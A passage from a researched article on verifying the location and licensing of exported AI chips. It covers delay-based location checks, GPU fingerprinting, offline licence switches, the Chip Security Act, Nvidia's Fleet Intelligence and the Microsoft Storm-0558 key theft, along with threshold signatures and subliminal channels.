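The delay limits the distance to whichever machine signed the reply. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur copies the key from a GPU to an ordinary computer, then ships the GPU to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. When a landmark in Malaysia sends a challenge, the computer signs it within a few milliseconds. The measured delay correctly shows that the computer is in Malaysia, but it can't reveal that the GPU is in Shenzhen.

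IAPS acknowledges that its method assumes the chip can keep its key secret, and leaves the cryptographic details to later work. Without a copy of the key, the company could have a computer in Kuala Lumpur forward each challenge to the GPU in Shenzhen, but every reply would then take at least 25 milliseconds longer by fibre, or 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum. Because of this delay, timing catches relays that ordinary attestation misses.

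This holds only if the GPU itself signs each message that the landmarks time. Most GPUs can't run an internet connection, so the server's main processor handles the exchange. According to the implementation plan, that processor should pass on only messages the GPU has signed, and must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely. If the GPU signed once at the start of a session and the main processor answered all the timed messages after that, the landmarks would locate the main processor, not the GPU.

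If each chip has its own key, a smuggler must copy one key for every chip he hides, as with the register of servers described earlier. He would not need to copy them if he had the manufacturer's issuer key, unless the landmarks accepted only public keys that the manufacturer had recorded before export. IAPS and the implementation plan both recommend a central register of chips, mainly so that regulators know where each chip is supposed to be. This register could also hold the recorded public keys.

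Smugglers could disconnect the chips from the internet instead of attempting forgery. The landmarks would then show only that the chips had stopped responding. IAPS would treat this silence as suspicious, and the implementation plan would require owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of service. But chips also stop responding when they fail, and a shell company that has already dissolved can't answer questions about its chips.

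### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location checks on advanced chips. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

The bill then entered negotiations over the annual defence bill. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version already included it, and that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers without endorsing it. American authorities were also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

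In early December, the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed agreed to put it in the final defence package, according to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. Her sources said it had changed very little in the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location, or monitoring the inventory, of advanced chips sent abroad. It does not prescribe a technology. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, lists three acceptable methods: site inspections, sworn statements by the company, and signals from the chip. A stolen key matters only for chip signals. However, inspections take staff that the export control agency doesn't have, and sworn statements depend on the company's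 honesty, so a shell company could simply lie.

Under the Senate text that the U.S. Congress published in 2025, a company with an export licence must promptly tell the government if it gets credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user, or has been the target of tampering. Tampering includes attempts to "disable, spoof, manipulate, mislead or circumvent" the location check. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website adds "falsify" to the list.

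Using a copied key would fall under any of these verbs, but the exporter can report it only after learning of it. A chip with a cloned key appears to answer normally from its registered address, so there may be nothing to report until somebody finds the original chip in another country. The duty to report also doesn't make the key harder to copy. The 2025 text relies on a study for that, which the Commerce Department must finish within a year of enactment. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the study would cover further security features, their resistance to tampering and the cost of getting around them at scale. That cost is the most useful of these to know, because it depends on how many chips share a key.

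The Act would not let anyone switch off a chip that turned up in the wrong country. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of its sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

### Nvidia's location software

In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By the end of that year, Nvidia had built software that could help detect diverted chips. *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, describes an optional program that would use the GPUs' attestation features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location. An Nvidia official said the estimate would be about as accurate as those of other internet services. Nvidia stressed that customers would install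 the program themselves and that it could not disable anything. "There is no kill switch", the company said in a statement quoted by TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia presents it mainly as a tool for running a data centre, with alerts for overheating and failing parts. A small open-source program on each server sends GPU data to Nvidia's cloud. It also collects a signed statement of each GPU's identity and configuration, which Nvidia's attestation service checks daily or on request.

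Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Without a signature from the GPU, the data are only as trustworthy as the server that sends them, and an owner can rewrite an open-source program to report any serial numbers. To fake the signed data on the newer chips, the owner would need the GPU's key. But a signed statement that arrives once a day shows only that the GPU still exists and has the right software, not where it is, unless somebody also times the response. Nvidia's technical introduction describes what the GPU signs without mentioning location, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company has not specified how it will check location for government audits.

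A voluntary tool can't do much about smuggling because operators with something to hide can decline to install it, as Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia has since begun to use its position as a supplier to get customers to enrol. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official partners, a status that gives them better access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to meet House committees in private, Nvidia announced that some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also visit customers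 after delivery to check that the chips are still there. The visits may prove the better safeguard, since a copied key would not help an owner whose chips are missing.

Nvidia has been much less receptive to mandatory checks in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. According to Infobae, however, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could certainly comply, although they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on this. In October, when MIT Technology Review asked about tracking, the company replied that known smuggling was negligible compared with the computing capacity China already had.

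Foster and the trade association could both be right. Nvidia can evidently track the chips of customers who cooperate, and it now requires some customers to do so. But the same check is untested against an owner who is prepared to open the chip. IAPS similarly expects delay checks to deter companies that fear getting caught, and to raise a hostile state's costs without reliably stopping it. The checks are cheap enough to seem worthwhile for export control, as long as nobody treats a valid signature as proof that the chip itself is there.

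### Recognising the chip by its variation

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose to do without the key, which they argue a well-equipped laboratory could extract. Their method identifies a GPU by the slight manufacturing differences between chips of the same design. Engineers call a circuit or material used in this way a physically unclonable function (PUF), and some proposed enclosures for AI hardware rely on one to reveal tampering. Tee and Happel's method needs only software, so a chipmaker could use it on its current chips.

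A GPU contains many processing units that work at the same time. In each round of Tee and Happel's program, every unit waits briefly and then takes the next number from a shared counter, so the numbers show the order in which the units reached it. Differences between chips affect this order. The program runs many rounds, and the full list of numbers is the chip's fingerprint.

The program takes a seed from the verifier to stop an owner from replaying an old fingerprint. This seed is a challenge, unlike the secret seed stored in a SecurID token. It determines how long each unit waits in each round and which of its threads (strands of work) takes part, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint.

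1. Before a GPU is sold, its maker runs the program on it with a set of random seeds, several times for each seed, and records the results.
2. After the sale, a server sends the GPU one of the seeds that it has not used before.
3. The GPU runs the program and returns the fingerprint. The server notes how long this took.
4. The server compares the reply with the recorded fingerprints for that seed. It adds up the differences between the numbers, position by position, and looks for the smallest total.

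In a toy example, four units run a single race. GPU A's recorded fingerprint is 1, 2, 3, 4, and GPU B's is 4, 1, 3, 2. A reply of 1, 2, 4, 3 differs from A's record by 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and from B's by 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, so it probably came from A. The match isn't perfect because the same GPU gives slightly different results each time.

Researchers had already shown that GPUs differ enough to tell apart. Forlin and colleagues used the errors a GPU makes as a PUF in 2020, and the DrawnApart technique identified GPUs remotely in 2022. In 2025, Hohentanner and colleagues used a race for a shared counter to fingerprint GPUs through web browsers. They presented this as a privacy threat because a website could recognise visitors by their hardware. Tee and Happel refined the race by adding a warm-up, letting only one thread in each unit compete at a time, and resynchronising all the units at intervals.

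### The test on 24 GPUs

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs from a cloud service and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, which gave 480 fingerprints. For every GPU and seed, they registered the GPU with eight of the ten runs and tried to identify it from the other two. They repeated this for the different ways of dividing the runs.

| Verification | Correct identifications | 95 per cent confidence interval |
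|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8 per cent | 97.3 to 99.5 per cent |
| The better match of two runs | 100 per cent | 98.5 to 100 per cent |

In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, changing the seed clearly changed the fingerprint.

These are good results for a first attempt, but an error rate of 1.2 per cent would mean 120 wrong identifications each time a regulator checked 10,000 chips. Even the perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5 per cent, or 150 chips in 10,000. The test also compared each fingerprint with only 24 GPUs. With thousands of GPUs on file, more of them will resemble one another, and Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per chip to stay accurate.

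A regulator would normally know which chip should be responding, so it would only need to compare the fingerprint with that chip's own record rather than identify the chip among thousands. It would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. If the tolerance is too small, honest owners fail the check, and if it is too large, another GPU can stand in for the missing one. Tee and Happel found that a GPU's fingerprint occasionally varied a good deal between runs, which makes the tolerance harder to set.

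Tee and Happel also don't claim to know how long a fingerprint lasts. A chip registered at the factory will travel, restart many times and run hot for years, and any of these might change the outcome of the races. They suggest recording fingerprints under a range of conditions, or learning to correct for the changes.

### Three seconds leave room to move the chip

Each run took about 2.9 seconds, whereas the scheme infers distance from delays of milliseconds. A 1 per cent variation in run time is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 4,350 km and back at the speed of light, or 2,900 km and back through fibre. To keep the uncertainty to 100 km in fibre, the regulator would have to predict the run time to within 1 millisecond, or about 0.03 per cent.

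An owner could also speed up the program on purpose. In IAPS's example, the round trip to Osaka takes about 9 milliseconds from Tokyo and 48 from Shanghai, so an owner who wanted to move the GPU to Shanghai would have to cut 39 milliseconds, or 1.35 per cent, from the run time. Tee and Happel warn that he might do this by running the chip above its normal clock speed or improving the code. He would have a strong incentive to try, and the regulator, which knows much less about the GPU's internals than Nvidia does, would struggle to prove that such a speed-up was impossible.

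A shorter run would reduce the error in proportion. If the program took 10 milliseconds, a 1 per cent variation in its running time would correspond to only 15 km. But the program needs many rounds to separate the chips from the noise, so a run that short would probably identify them much less reliably.

Timing a quick signature and asking for the fingerprint separately, with no strict deadline for the fingerprint, fails if the key has been copied. The computer in Kuala Lumpur would sign the timed challenge itself, forward the seed to the GPU in Shenzhen and send back a genuine fingerprint three seconds later. The regulator would learn that the GPU still worked and that its owner could reach it, but not where it was.

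The method also fails if the owner can calculate a fingerprint quickly without the GPU, for example with an accurate enough model of how its units behave. Tee and Happel say that nobody has ruled this out. They developed the program by trial and error, without a detailed understanding of the chip, and think that proving its security would take repeated attempts to break it and probably Nvidia's help. They suggest creating many different fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who had beaten the known ones would still fear a new one. A program written after a GPU was sold would have no recorded answers to compare with, so the maker would have to run all the programs on each GPU before selling it, and the unused ones would be another secret to keep.

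### The stored questions and answers

Unlike a list of public keys, a list of fingerprints has to stay secret. The verifier can use each seed only once, because the chip's owner can store the answer, so it needs a stock of unused seeds and their correct answers. Someone who copied that stock could answer every challenge from a laptop, waiting the usual 2.9 seconds before replying. The theft would compromise the checks on every registered chip until the verifier replaced its records, much as the theft from RSA's seed warehouse exposed its customers' tokens.

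The chip's owner would need only the seeds, not the answers. A verifier that checks a GPU once a day for three years needs 1,095 seeds. If the owner got the list, he could run them all on his GPU in about 53 minutes, save the fingerprints and ship the GPU abroad. He couldn't do this by guessing the seeds if they came from a large enough range. In a year of continuous running, the GPU would get through fewer than 11 million seeds, and even a 32-bit seed has more than 4 billion possible values.

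In Tee and Happel's description, the maker runs one set of seeds on every GPU. This suited their experiment, which compared different GPUs' answers to the same seed. In real use, an owner who saw a seed arrive at one GPU could immediately run it on all his others and save the results for later. The verifier could prevent this by giving each GPU its own seeds.

Replacing a stolen list would be slow. Registering one GPU for three years of daily checks takes about seven hours, using eight runs per seed as in the experiment. At the factory, this only adds expense. After a theft, however, the GPUs would be in their owners' data centres, and the verifier could not collect new fingerprints over the internet because it could no longer tell which machine was sending them. It would have to send people to every site, whereas RSA could mail new tokens to its customers.

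The verifier can limit what one break-in exposes. The landmarks, which may be rented servers in dozens of countries, don't need the full list. An offline machine could hold the list and release only the seeds for the day's checks, while the answers stayed in a central office that did the comparisons. Giving two agencies separate seeds, as suggested earlier for chips with shared secrets, would also help, but it would double each GPU's registration time to about 14 hours.

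## Licences that keep a chip running, and the key that signs them

A location check can show that a chip is missing, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. Offline licensing would make it stop, because a chip would work only while it had a current licence from a regulator. The chip can check a licence without holding any secret, so an owner would gain nothing by copying keys out of chips. A thief would instead target the regulator's signing key, since anyone with a copy could license every chip that accepts its signatures.

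### From random number to licence

A regulator can't count on reaching a smuggled chip with an order to switch off. It doesn't know where the chip is, and the new owner can keep it off the internet. The chip therefore has to stop by default, and only a new licence keeps it going. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the exchange:

1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner passes the number to the regulator. The owner can carry it out of the building on a memory stick, so the chip needs no network connection.
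2. If the regulator agrees that the owner may go on using the chip, it signs a licence for that number with its private key.
3. The owner loads the licence into the chip. The chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key, and checks that the licence is for the number it generated.
4. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the chip stops until it gets another licence. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the power comes on.

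Suppose the chip generates a 5 and the keys are the toy RSA keys used earlier, with 33 and 3 as the public key and 7 as the private key. The regulator raises 5 to the 7th power, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 14, as the licence. The chip raises 14 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder matches the 5 it generated, so the licence is genuine. If the chip generates a 9 the next time, the old licence no longer works, because it still gives 5.

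### A firmware version for chips already sold

An earlier design, proposed in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), would add the licence check to a chip's firmware through an update and need no new hardware. It built on two reports from January 2024 that set out the general idea. The chip needs to reject firmware that its maker hasn't signed, block a return to older versions, and have some memory that the owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's published description of the H100 suggests it has all three features. Petrie guessed that a first version would take three months to develop and a sturdier one six.

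Each licence is a small signed file with the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. In this version, the chip records the number of the last licence it used and accepts only higher ones, so it normally needs no random number. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie uses licence requests with random numbers instead.

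The chip's record of used licences has to be permanent, and the chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits to store it. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life needs licences that last about 18 days each. Longer licences give a smuggler more time before the chip stops.

Owners could also save up licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators ask for an attestation that the chip has used its old ones. This makes the scheme depend on the chip's attestation key again, because an owner with a copy of that key could report saved licences as used.

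The firmware version also depends on a second signing key, the chip maker's. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and only the maker's signature keeps the owner from changing it. Someone with the maker's signing key could load firmware that accepts licences signed with a different key or has no licence check. If each of the two signing keys has an independent 5 per cent chance of theft, the chance that at least one is stolen is 9.75 per cent. An employee of the maker could also put a back door into firmware that the company then signs as usual.

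### Thousands of small switches

Petrie's 2025 design builds thousands of licence-checking "security blocks" into the silicon. Each block generates its own random number, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance. It also does a small part of the chip's ordinary work, such as sending data left or right depending on the first digit of an address. When a block's allowance runs out, that part of the work stops and the chip's results become useless.

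The blocks are small. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would increase its transistor count by about 0.5 per cent.

To run a chip without licences, an attacker would have to disable the blocks one by one without damaging the working circuits beside them. If he succeeds 99 per cent of the time at each block and the chip has 1,000 blocks, his chance of disabling them all is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. Having many blocks helps the defender because the attacker must defeat every one, whereas a thief on the Secret Network needed only one weak machine among many.

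That calculation assumes the blocks fail independently, which would not be true if they all had the same design flaw. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip. Ansari points out that the blocks are also vulnerable because they lie exposed across the chip with no sealed boundary around them, unlike a single guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. Ansari also cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls and another four years to get them into wide use.

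### The chance that an old licence works again

An owner could keep old licences and restart a block again and again, hoping that it repeats a number. The numbers have 128 bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Petrie estimates how many licences would already exist after five years, for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day:

10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹²

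The paper gives the product as 36 × 10¹², which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. With the corrected figure, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁶, not 1 in 10²⁵ as the paper has it. The mistake doesn't affect Petrie's conclusion that the chance of a match is negligible. An owner who had collected all those licences and generated a billion new numbers a second for a century would have about a 1 in 30 million chance of a match.

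The estimate depends on the numbers being random. If an owner could make the generator repeat a number, an old licence would work again, so Petrie combines several sources of randomness. Other blocks could avoid the need for randomness by joining their own ID to a permanent count of the licences they have used. For daily licences over five years, 2,000 bits of write-once memory would be enough to hold the count.

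### The key worth stealing

In the main design, an owner who opens the chip and reads everything in it still can't write a licence. The public key can only check signatures, and each random number is good for one licence.

A thief with a copy of the regulator's private key can sign whatever numbers his chips generate. All 10,000 blocks will accept the result, because each signature is valid. Petrie acknowledges that this would bypass the off-switch completely. The theft would also be hard to notice, because forged licences go straight from the thief's computer to the chip and the regulator never receives a copy. The regulator might notice that nobody was requesting licences for certain chips, but requests also stop when chips break or owners retire them.

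Some of Petrie's extra block designs put secrets back on the chip in case somebody breaks the signature method. One kind shares a 256-bit key with the regulator. Another holds 10,000 random bits, and a valid licence must include 50 that the block selects. The regulator needs a copy of all these secrets, so it would have a database to guard, as RSA did. But if a chip combined these blocks with ones that check signatures, a thief would need both the database and the signing key, which would improve security if the regulator stored them separately.

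### The Microsoft key of 2016

A theft discovered at Microsoft in 2023 shows how much access a stolen issuer key can give. When somebody logs in to a Microsoft account, the company's servers issue a token, a signed message that identifies the user to other services. In May 2023, intruders began signing their own tokens with a key Microsoft had created in 2016. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, they got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador to China, and the intruders downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

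Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Board describes it as affiliated with the Chinese government. The Board also reports that industry links the group to the 2011 attack on RSA, and states that the attackers in that case stole the keys that generate token codes. RSA itself had not said whether those keys were stolen.

The 2016 key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had started publishing the public keys for its consumer and business systems in one list, and had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell the two kinds of key apart. The stolen key could therefore open almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service for organisations. It could also have opened other applications that trust Microsoft logins, although Microsoft was confident that the intruders had used it only for e-mail.

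Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Its staff changed the consumer keys by hand, and after a large cloud outage linked to that process, the company stopped changing them altogether. It had no alarm for old keys. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June 2023, by the Board's timeline, 27 months after its planned retirement.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 and 16 June its security staff saw unusual access to mailboxes, partly through an alarm they had written. The alarm used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence, which few of the other victims had. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen a password or compromised a device. According to the Board, Microsoft discovered on 26 June that somebody was forging tokens.

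Nobody has publicly explained how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 theories, including a dishonest employee and a secret quantum computer. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave a probable answer that September. A signing system had crashed in 2021, the company wrote, and the file saved during the crash had contained the key and ended up on a network the intruders could reach. Microsoft had never found such a file. It admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November but did not correct its public account until March 2024. The Board could not establish whether the group had taken other keys.

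Even so, Microsoft was better placed to catch forgeries than a chip regulator would be. The forged tokens had to pass through Microsoft's own servers, where it could detect and reject them. After it cancelled the key, only the intruders were still trying to use it, and their attempts helped Microsoft work out whose accounts they had entered. Forged chip licences would go to machines in the thief's own building, where the regulator could neither see nor block them.

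### What Microsoft changed

Within about ten days of cancelling the key, Microsoft had corrected the software that confused consumer and business keys and replaced its other signing keys. The larger repairs took years. By September 2024 the company had moved its signing keys into hardware security modules (HSMs). TechTarget reports that the HSMs now generate, store and automatically replace the keys. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) adds that the service signing consumer tokens runs in virtual machines protected by TEEs, in buildings Microsoft controls.

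By Microsoft's own figures, about 95 per cent of the machines that sign business tokens had also moved by November 2025, and its standard software checked more than 94 per cent of those tokens within the company. That checking should make another mix-up between keys less likely. Microsoft had also divided up many of its keys so that each covers less. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that the company had met three objectives of its wider security programme and made significant progress on twelve.

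The Board recommended that cloud companies in general go further by replacing signing keys often, for example every month, and giving each customer a separate key. It also recommended recording every token at issue, so that a server can reject any token that isn't in the record, even if the signature is valid. A licensing regulator could keep a similar record, but an offline chip couldn't consult it. If chips kept their own lists of the licences they had accepted, inspectors could still compare those lists with the regulator's record, and a licence that appeared only on a chip would expose the theft.

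Using separate keys would be easier to apply to chips. Petrie suggests a different licensing key for each batch of chips. A thief who stole one key could then run only the chips in that batch, which is the same limit that Android's batch keys provide. This wouldn't help if the regulator kept all the keys in one place and a thief stole them all.

### What a hardware security module can do

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that generates a private key and signs messages without releasing the key. An intruder who breaks into a regulator's network therefore can't copy the key as he could copy a file. Intruders obtained the Microsoft key, and a working HSM is meant to block most of the ways they could have done so.

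A hardware security module (HSM) signs what its operators' computers send it, so an attacker who controls those computers can get licences signed without having the key. The attacker loses this ability once the regulator removes them from the computers, whereas a thief who has copied the key can keep signing. To detect this misuse of the HSM, the regulator should compare the number of signatures it makes with the number of licences approved.

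The volume of signatures may be a problem. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that ordinary HSMs may not be practical at some scales, though it wants companies to keep keys isolated and release them as little as possible. In Petrie's example, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each need 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 signatures a second. The regulator could instead sign one combined fingerprint of all the numbers from a chip, which would cut the rate to about 23 signatures a second. Each block would then need extra circuitry to check that the fingerprint covered its number.

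The 2024 firmware version is much easier to serve. A million chips on weekly licences need fewer than two signatures a second. Because those licences contain no random number, the regulator can also sign them months ahead, on an HSM with no network connection. A thief who stole the finished licences would get only the allowances written in them, for the chips they named. The random-number design needs a signing system that can respond at any time, much like Google's remote provisioning system for phones.

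### Splitting the key among five holders

Petrie suggested in 2024 that several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two-thirds, could sign each licence. The chip could check a separate signature from each regulator, but it would need all their public keys and more circuitry. With a threshold signature, a set number of holders of key shares jointly produce one ordinary signature, which the chip checks with one public key as before.

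The usual way to divide the key is to hide it in the formula for a curve and give each holder one point on that curve. In a toy example, the private key is 7 and the formula is 7 + 2*x* + *x*², so the key is the curve's value at *x* = 0. The five holders get the values at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can recover the key. The first three would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two holders can't work it out, because curves of this kind through their two points can have any value at *x* = 0.

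In a threshold signature, the holders never do this sum openly. Each uses its own number to make part of a signature, and the parts combine into the signature that the key 7 would have made. The holders can also create their numbers jointly at the start, so the whole key never exists in one place.

Suppose that each of five holders has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised during the life of the key, independently of the others, and that a licence needs any three of them. A thief succeeds if he compromises three, four or five:

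- exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113 per cent
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.003 per cent
- all five: 0.05⁵ = 0.00003 per cent

The total is about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single holder.

The weak assumption in this calculation is that the five holders are compromised independently, because they may well buy the same HSM or run the same signing software. Suppose that 1 percentage point of each holder's 5 per cent risk comes from a flaw in a shared product that would expose all five at once. The chance that the scheme fails then rises to about 1.1 per cent, roughly nine times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. Adding more holders who use the same product would hardly help.

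A three-of-five scheme therefore needs at least three suppliers, with none serving more than two holders. A flaw at one supplier then gives the thief at most two of the three holders he needs. His chance of also compromising at least one of the remaining three is about 14 per cent, so a 1 per cent risk of such a flaw adds only about 0.14 percentage points to the total risk. The same reasoning applies to anything else the holders share, such as a cloud company, a maintenance contractor or a government that can give orders to three of them.

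### Three refusals stop every chip

Raising the number of signatures makes theft harder, but it also makes it easier for a few holders to block every licence.

| Holders who must sign | Chance that a thief compromises enough of them | Refusals that stop all licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6 per cent | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3 per cent | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12 per cent | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003 per cent | 2 |
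| 5 of 5 | 0.00003 per cent | 1 |

If three of five holders refuse to sign, the other two can't issue a licence. Every chip that depends on the key then stops when its allowance runs out, including chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. With daily licences, the chips would stop within about a day. The holders might refuse because of a political dispute or a court order. If the holders were five countries, any three could shut down the data centres of the other two.

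Holders can also lose their parts of the key by accident. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of permanently losing its part, the chance of losing three or more is again 0.12 per cent, and nobody could then license the chips again. Petrie lists the deliberate destruction of keys as a separate attack and recommends encrypted backups in several places. But each backup is another copy that a thief could find, so backups raise the 5 per cent risk of compromise.

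Petrie also proposes licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communications after a breakdown. Month-long licences would give owners more time to settle a dispute with the holders, but would also give a smuggler up to a month of use. For large data centres that many people depend on, the longer period seems better, since an accidental shutdown would do far more harm than a few extra weeks of unlicensed use.

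### Replacing a key fixed in silicon

Microsoft revoked its stolen key by changing its own servers. Under offline licensing, the chip checks the signature, and the owner decides what reaches the chip. An owner who has a stolen licence-signing key has no reason to install an update that revokes it.

If the public key that checks licences is stored in firmware, the regulator can at least repair honest owners' chips after the signing key is compromised. The maker signs new firmware containing a new public key, and the owners install it and block the old version. Dishonest owners' chips keep running on the old firmware with forged licences.

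In the embedded version, Petrie has the factory build the public key into the circuit, because a key written into memory after manufacture would be easier to set wrongly, by accident or on purpose. As a result, even an honest owner can't install a new key. If a thief copies the matching private key, every chip already made with that public key will accept forged licences for as long as the chip works, and the maker can put a new key only into future chips. At the three-year replacement rate that O'Gara and colleagues expect for AI chips, most of the affected chips would be out of use a few years after the theft, but a smuggler could keep using his for longer.

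Designers have to prepare for this before they make the chip. They could build in the public keys of three separate agencies and have a third of the blocks check licences against each key, so that the chip would run properly only with licences from all three. If each agency's key had the same 5 per cent risk of theft, the chance of a thief getting all three would be about 0.01 per cent. However, any one agency could then stop the chip by refusing to issue a licence or by losing its key.

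A chip could also change keys on a schedule without any message from outside. Suppose a designer builds in five public keys, and each block accepts the first key for its first 365 licences, the second for the next 365, and so on. If the chip needs a new licence every day, a thief who copied the current private key could use it for at most a year. The block would have to fix how much use one licence allows, or the thief could write a single licence for a century. It would also need the permanent licence count described earlier. Petrie warns that writing to this kind of memory takes a high-voltage supply that an attacker might disable, so a block would have to confirm that the count had gone up before adding to its allowance. The regulator would have to keep the private keys for later years offline and apart from the current one, since a thief who took all five could again license the chip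 for the rest of its life.

A fixed key also ties the chip to one signature method. With the method in Petrie's main design, a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key, so an attacker would not need to steal it. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) sets 2029 as the company's goal for moving its critical products to methods that should resist such computers. A chip sold before then with only the older method could not switch to a newer one. Petrie recommends that some blocks on every chip use a quantum-resistant method from the start.

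## Hardware that rival states could both trust

Offline licensing needs somebody to issue the licences, and rival states may not agree on who that should be. Each would also suspect the other's chips of spying or sending false reports. American weapons scientists faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when they looked for ways to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The signing methods they worked out carry over well to AI chips. Building a casing that protects the signing key is much harder for an AI chip, because it produces far more heat and data than the earthquake sensors used to detect nuclear tests.

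### Seismometers in the other country

Underground explosions shake the ground, so under the proposed ban each country would install seismometers on the other's territory. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, called the inspected country the host and the country receiving the data the monitor. He assumed that either might cheat. The host might replace the sensor's signal with a recording of quiet ground. The monitor might have built the sensor to send military secrets along with the seismic data, so the host would want to read every message before it left the country.

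Rival states can't both trust readings authenticated with a shared secret key, because anyone who can check a message with that key can also forge one. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit message with 16 zeroes added to the end, all encrypted with a secret key. The monitor decrypts the message and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeroes. A forger without the key can only guess, and one guess in 65,536 will pass. But the host needs the same key to read the message, and can use it to encrypt a false reading with the same 16 zeroes at the end.

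One workaround was to use a new key for each message and give the host that key as soon as the message was sent. The host could then read every message, but too late to stop a secret from getting out.

Key pairs remove the conflict because a host that has only the sensor's public key can check each message before forwarding it but can't forge one. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (1990) describes a seismometer with a tamper-proof module that signs each block of data and sends it to both countries, and perhaps to the United Nations. Key pairs also suit treaties with many members, because every member can check the data without being able to forge them. Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended them for this reason when Sandia studied the sensor network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

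### A secret inside a valid signature

Simmons also found that a host could check every signature and still miss a hidden message. In some signature methods, the signer picks a fresh random number each time, so each message has many valid signatures. A rigged sensor can pick a signature that encodes the hidden message.

In a toy version of one such method, the sensor's private key is 3. The sensor must report a reading of 1 and secretly send the monitor the number 9.

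1. The sensor uses the 9 where it should have used a random number. It raises 2 to the 9th power, which gives 512, and divides by 11. The remainder, 6, is the first half of the signature.
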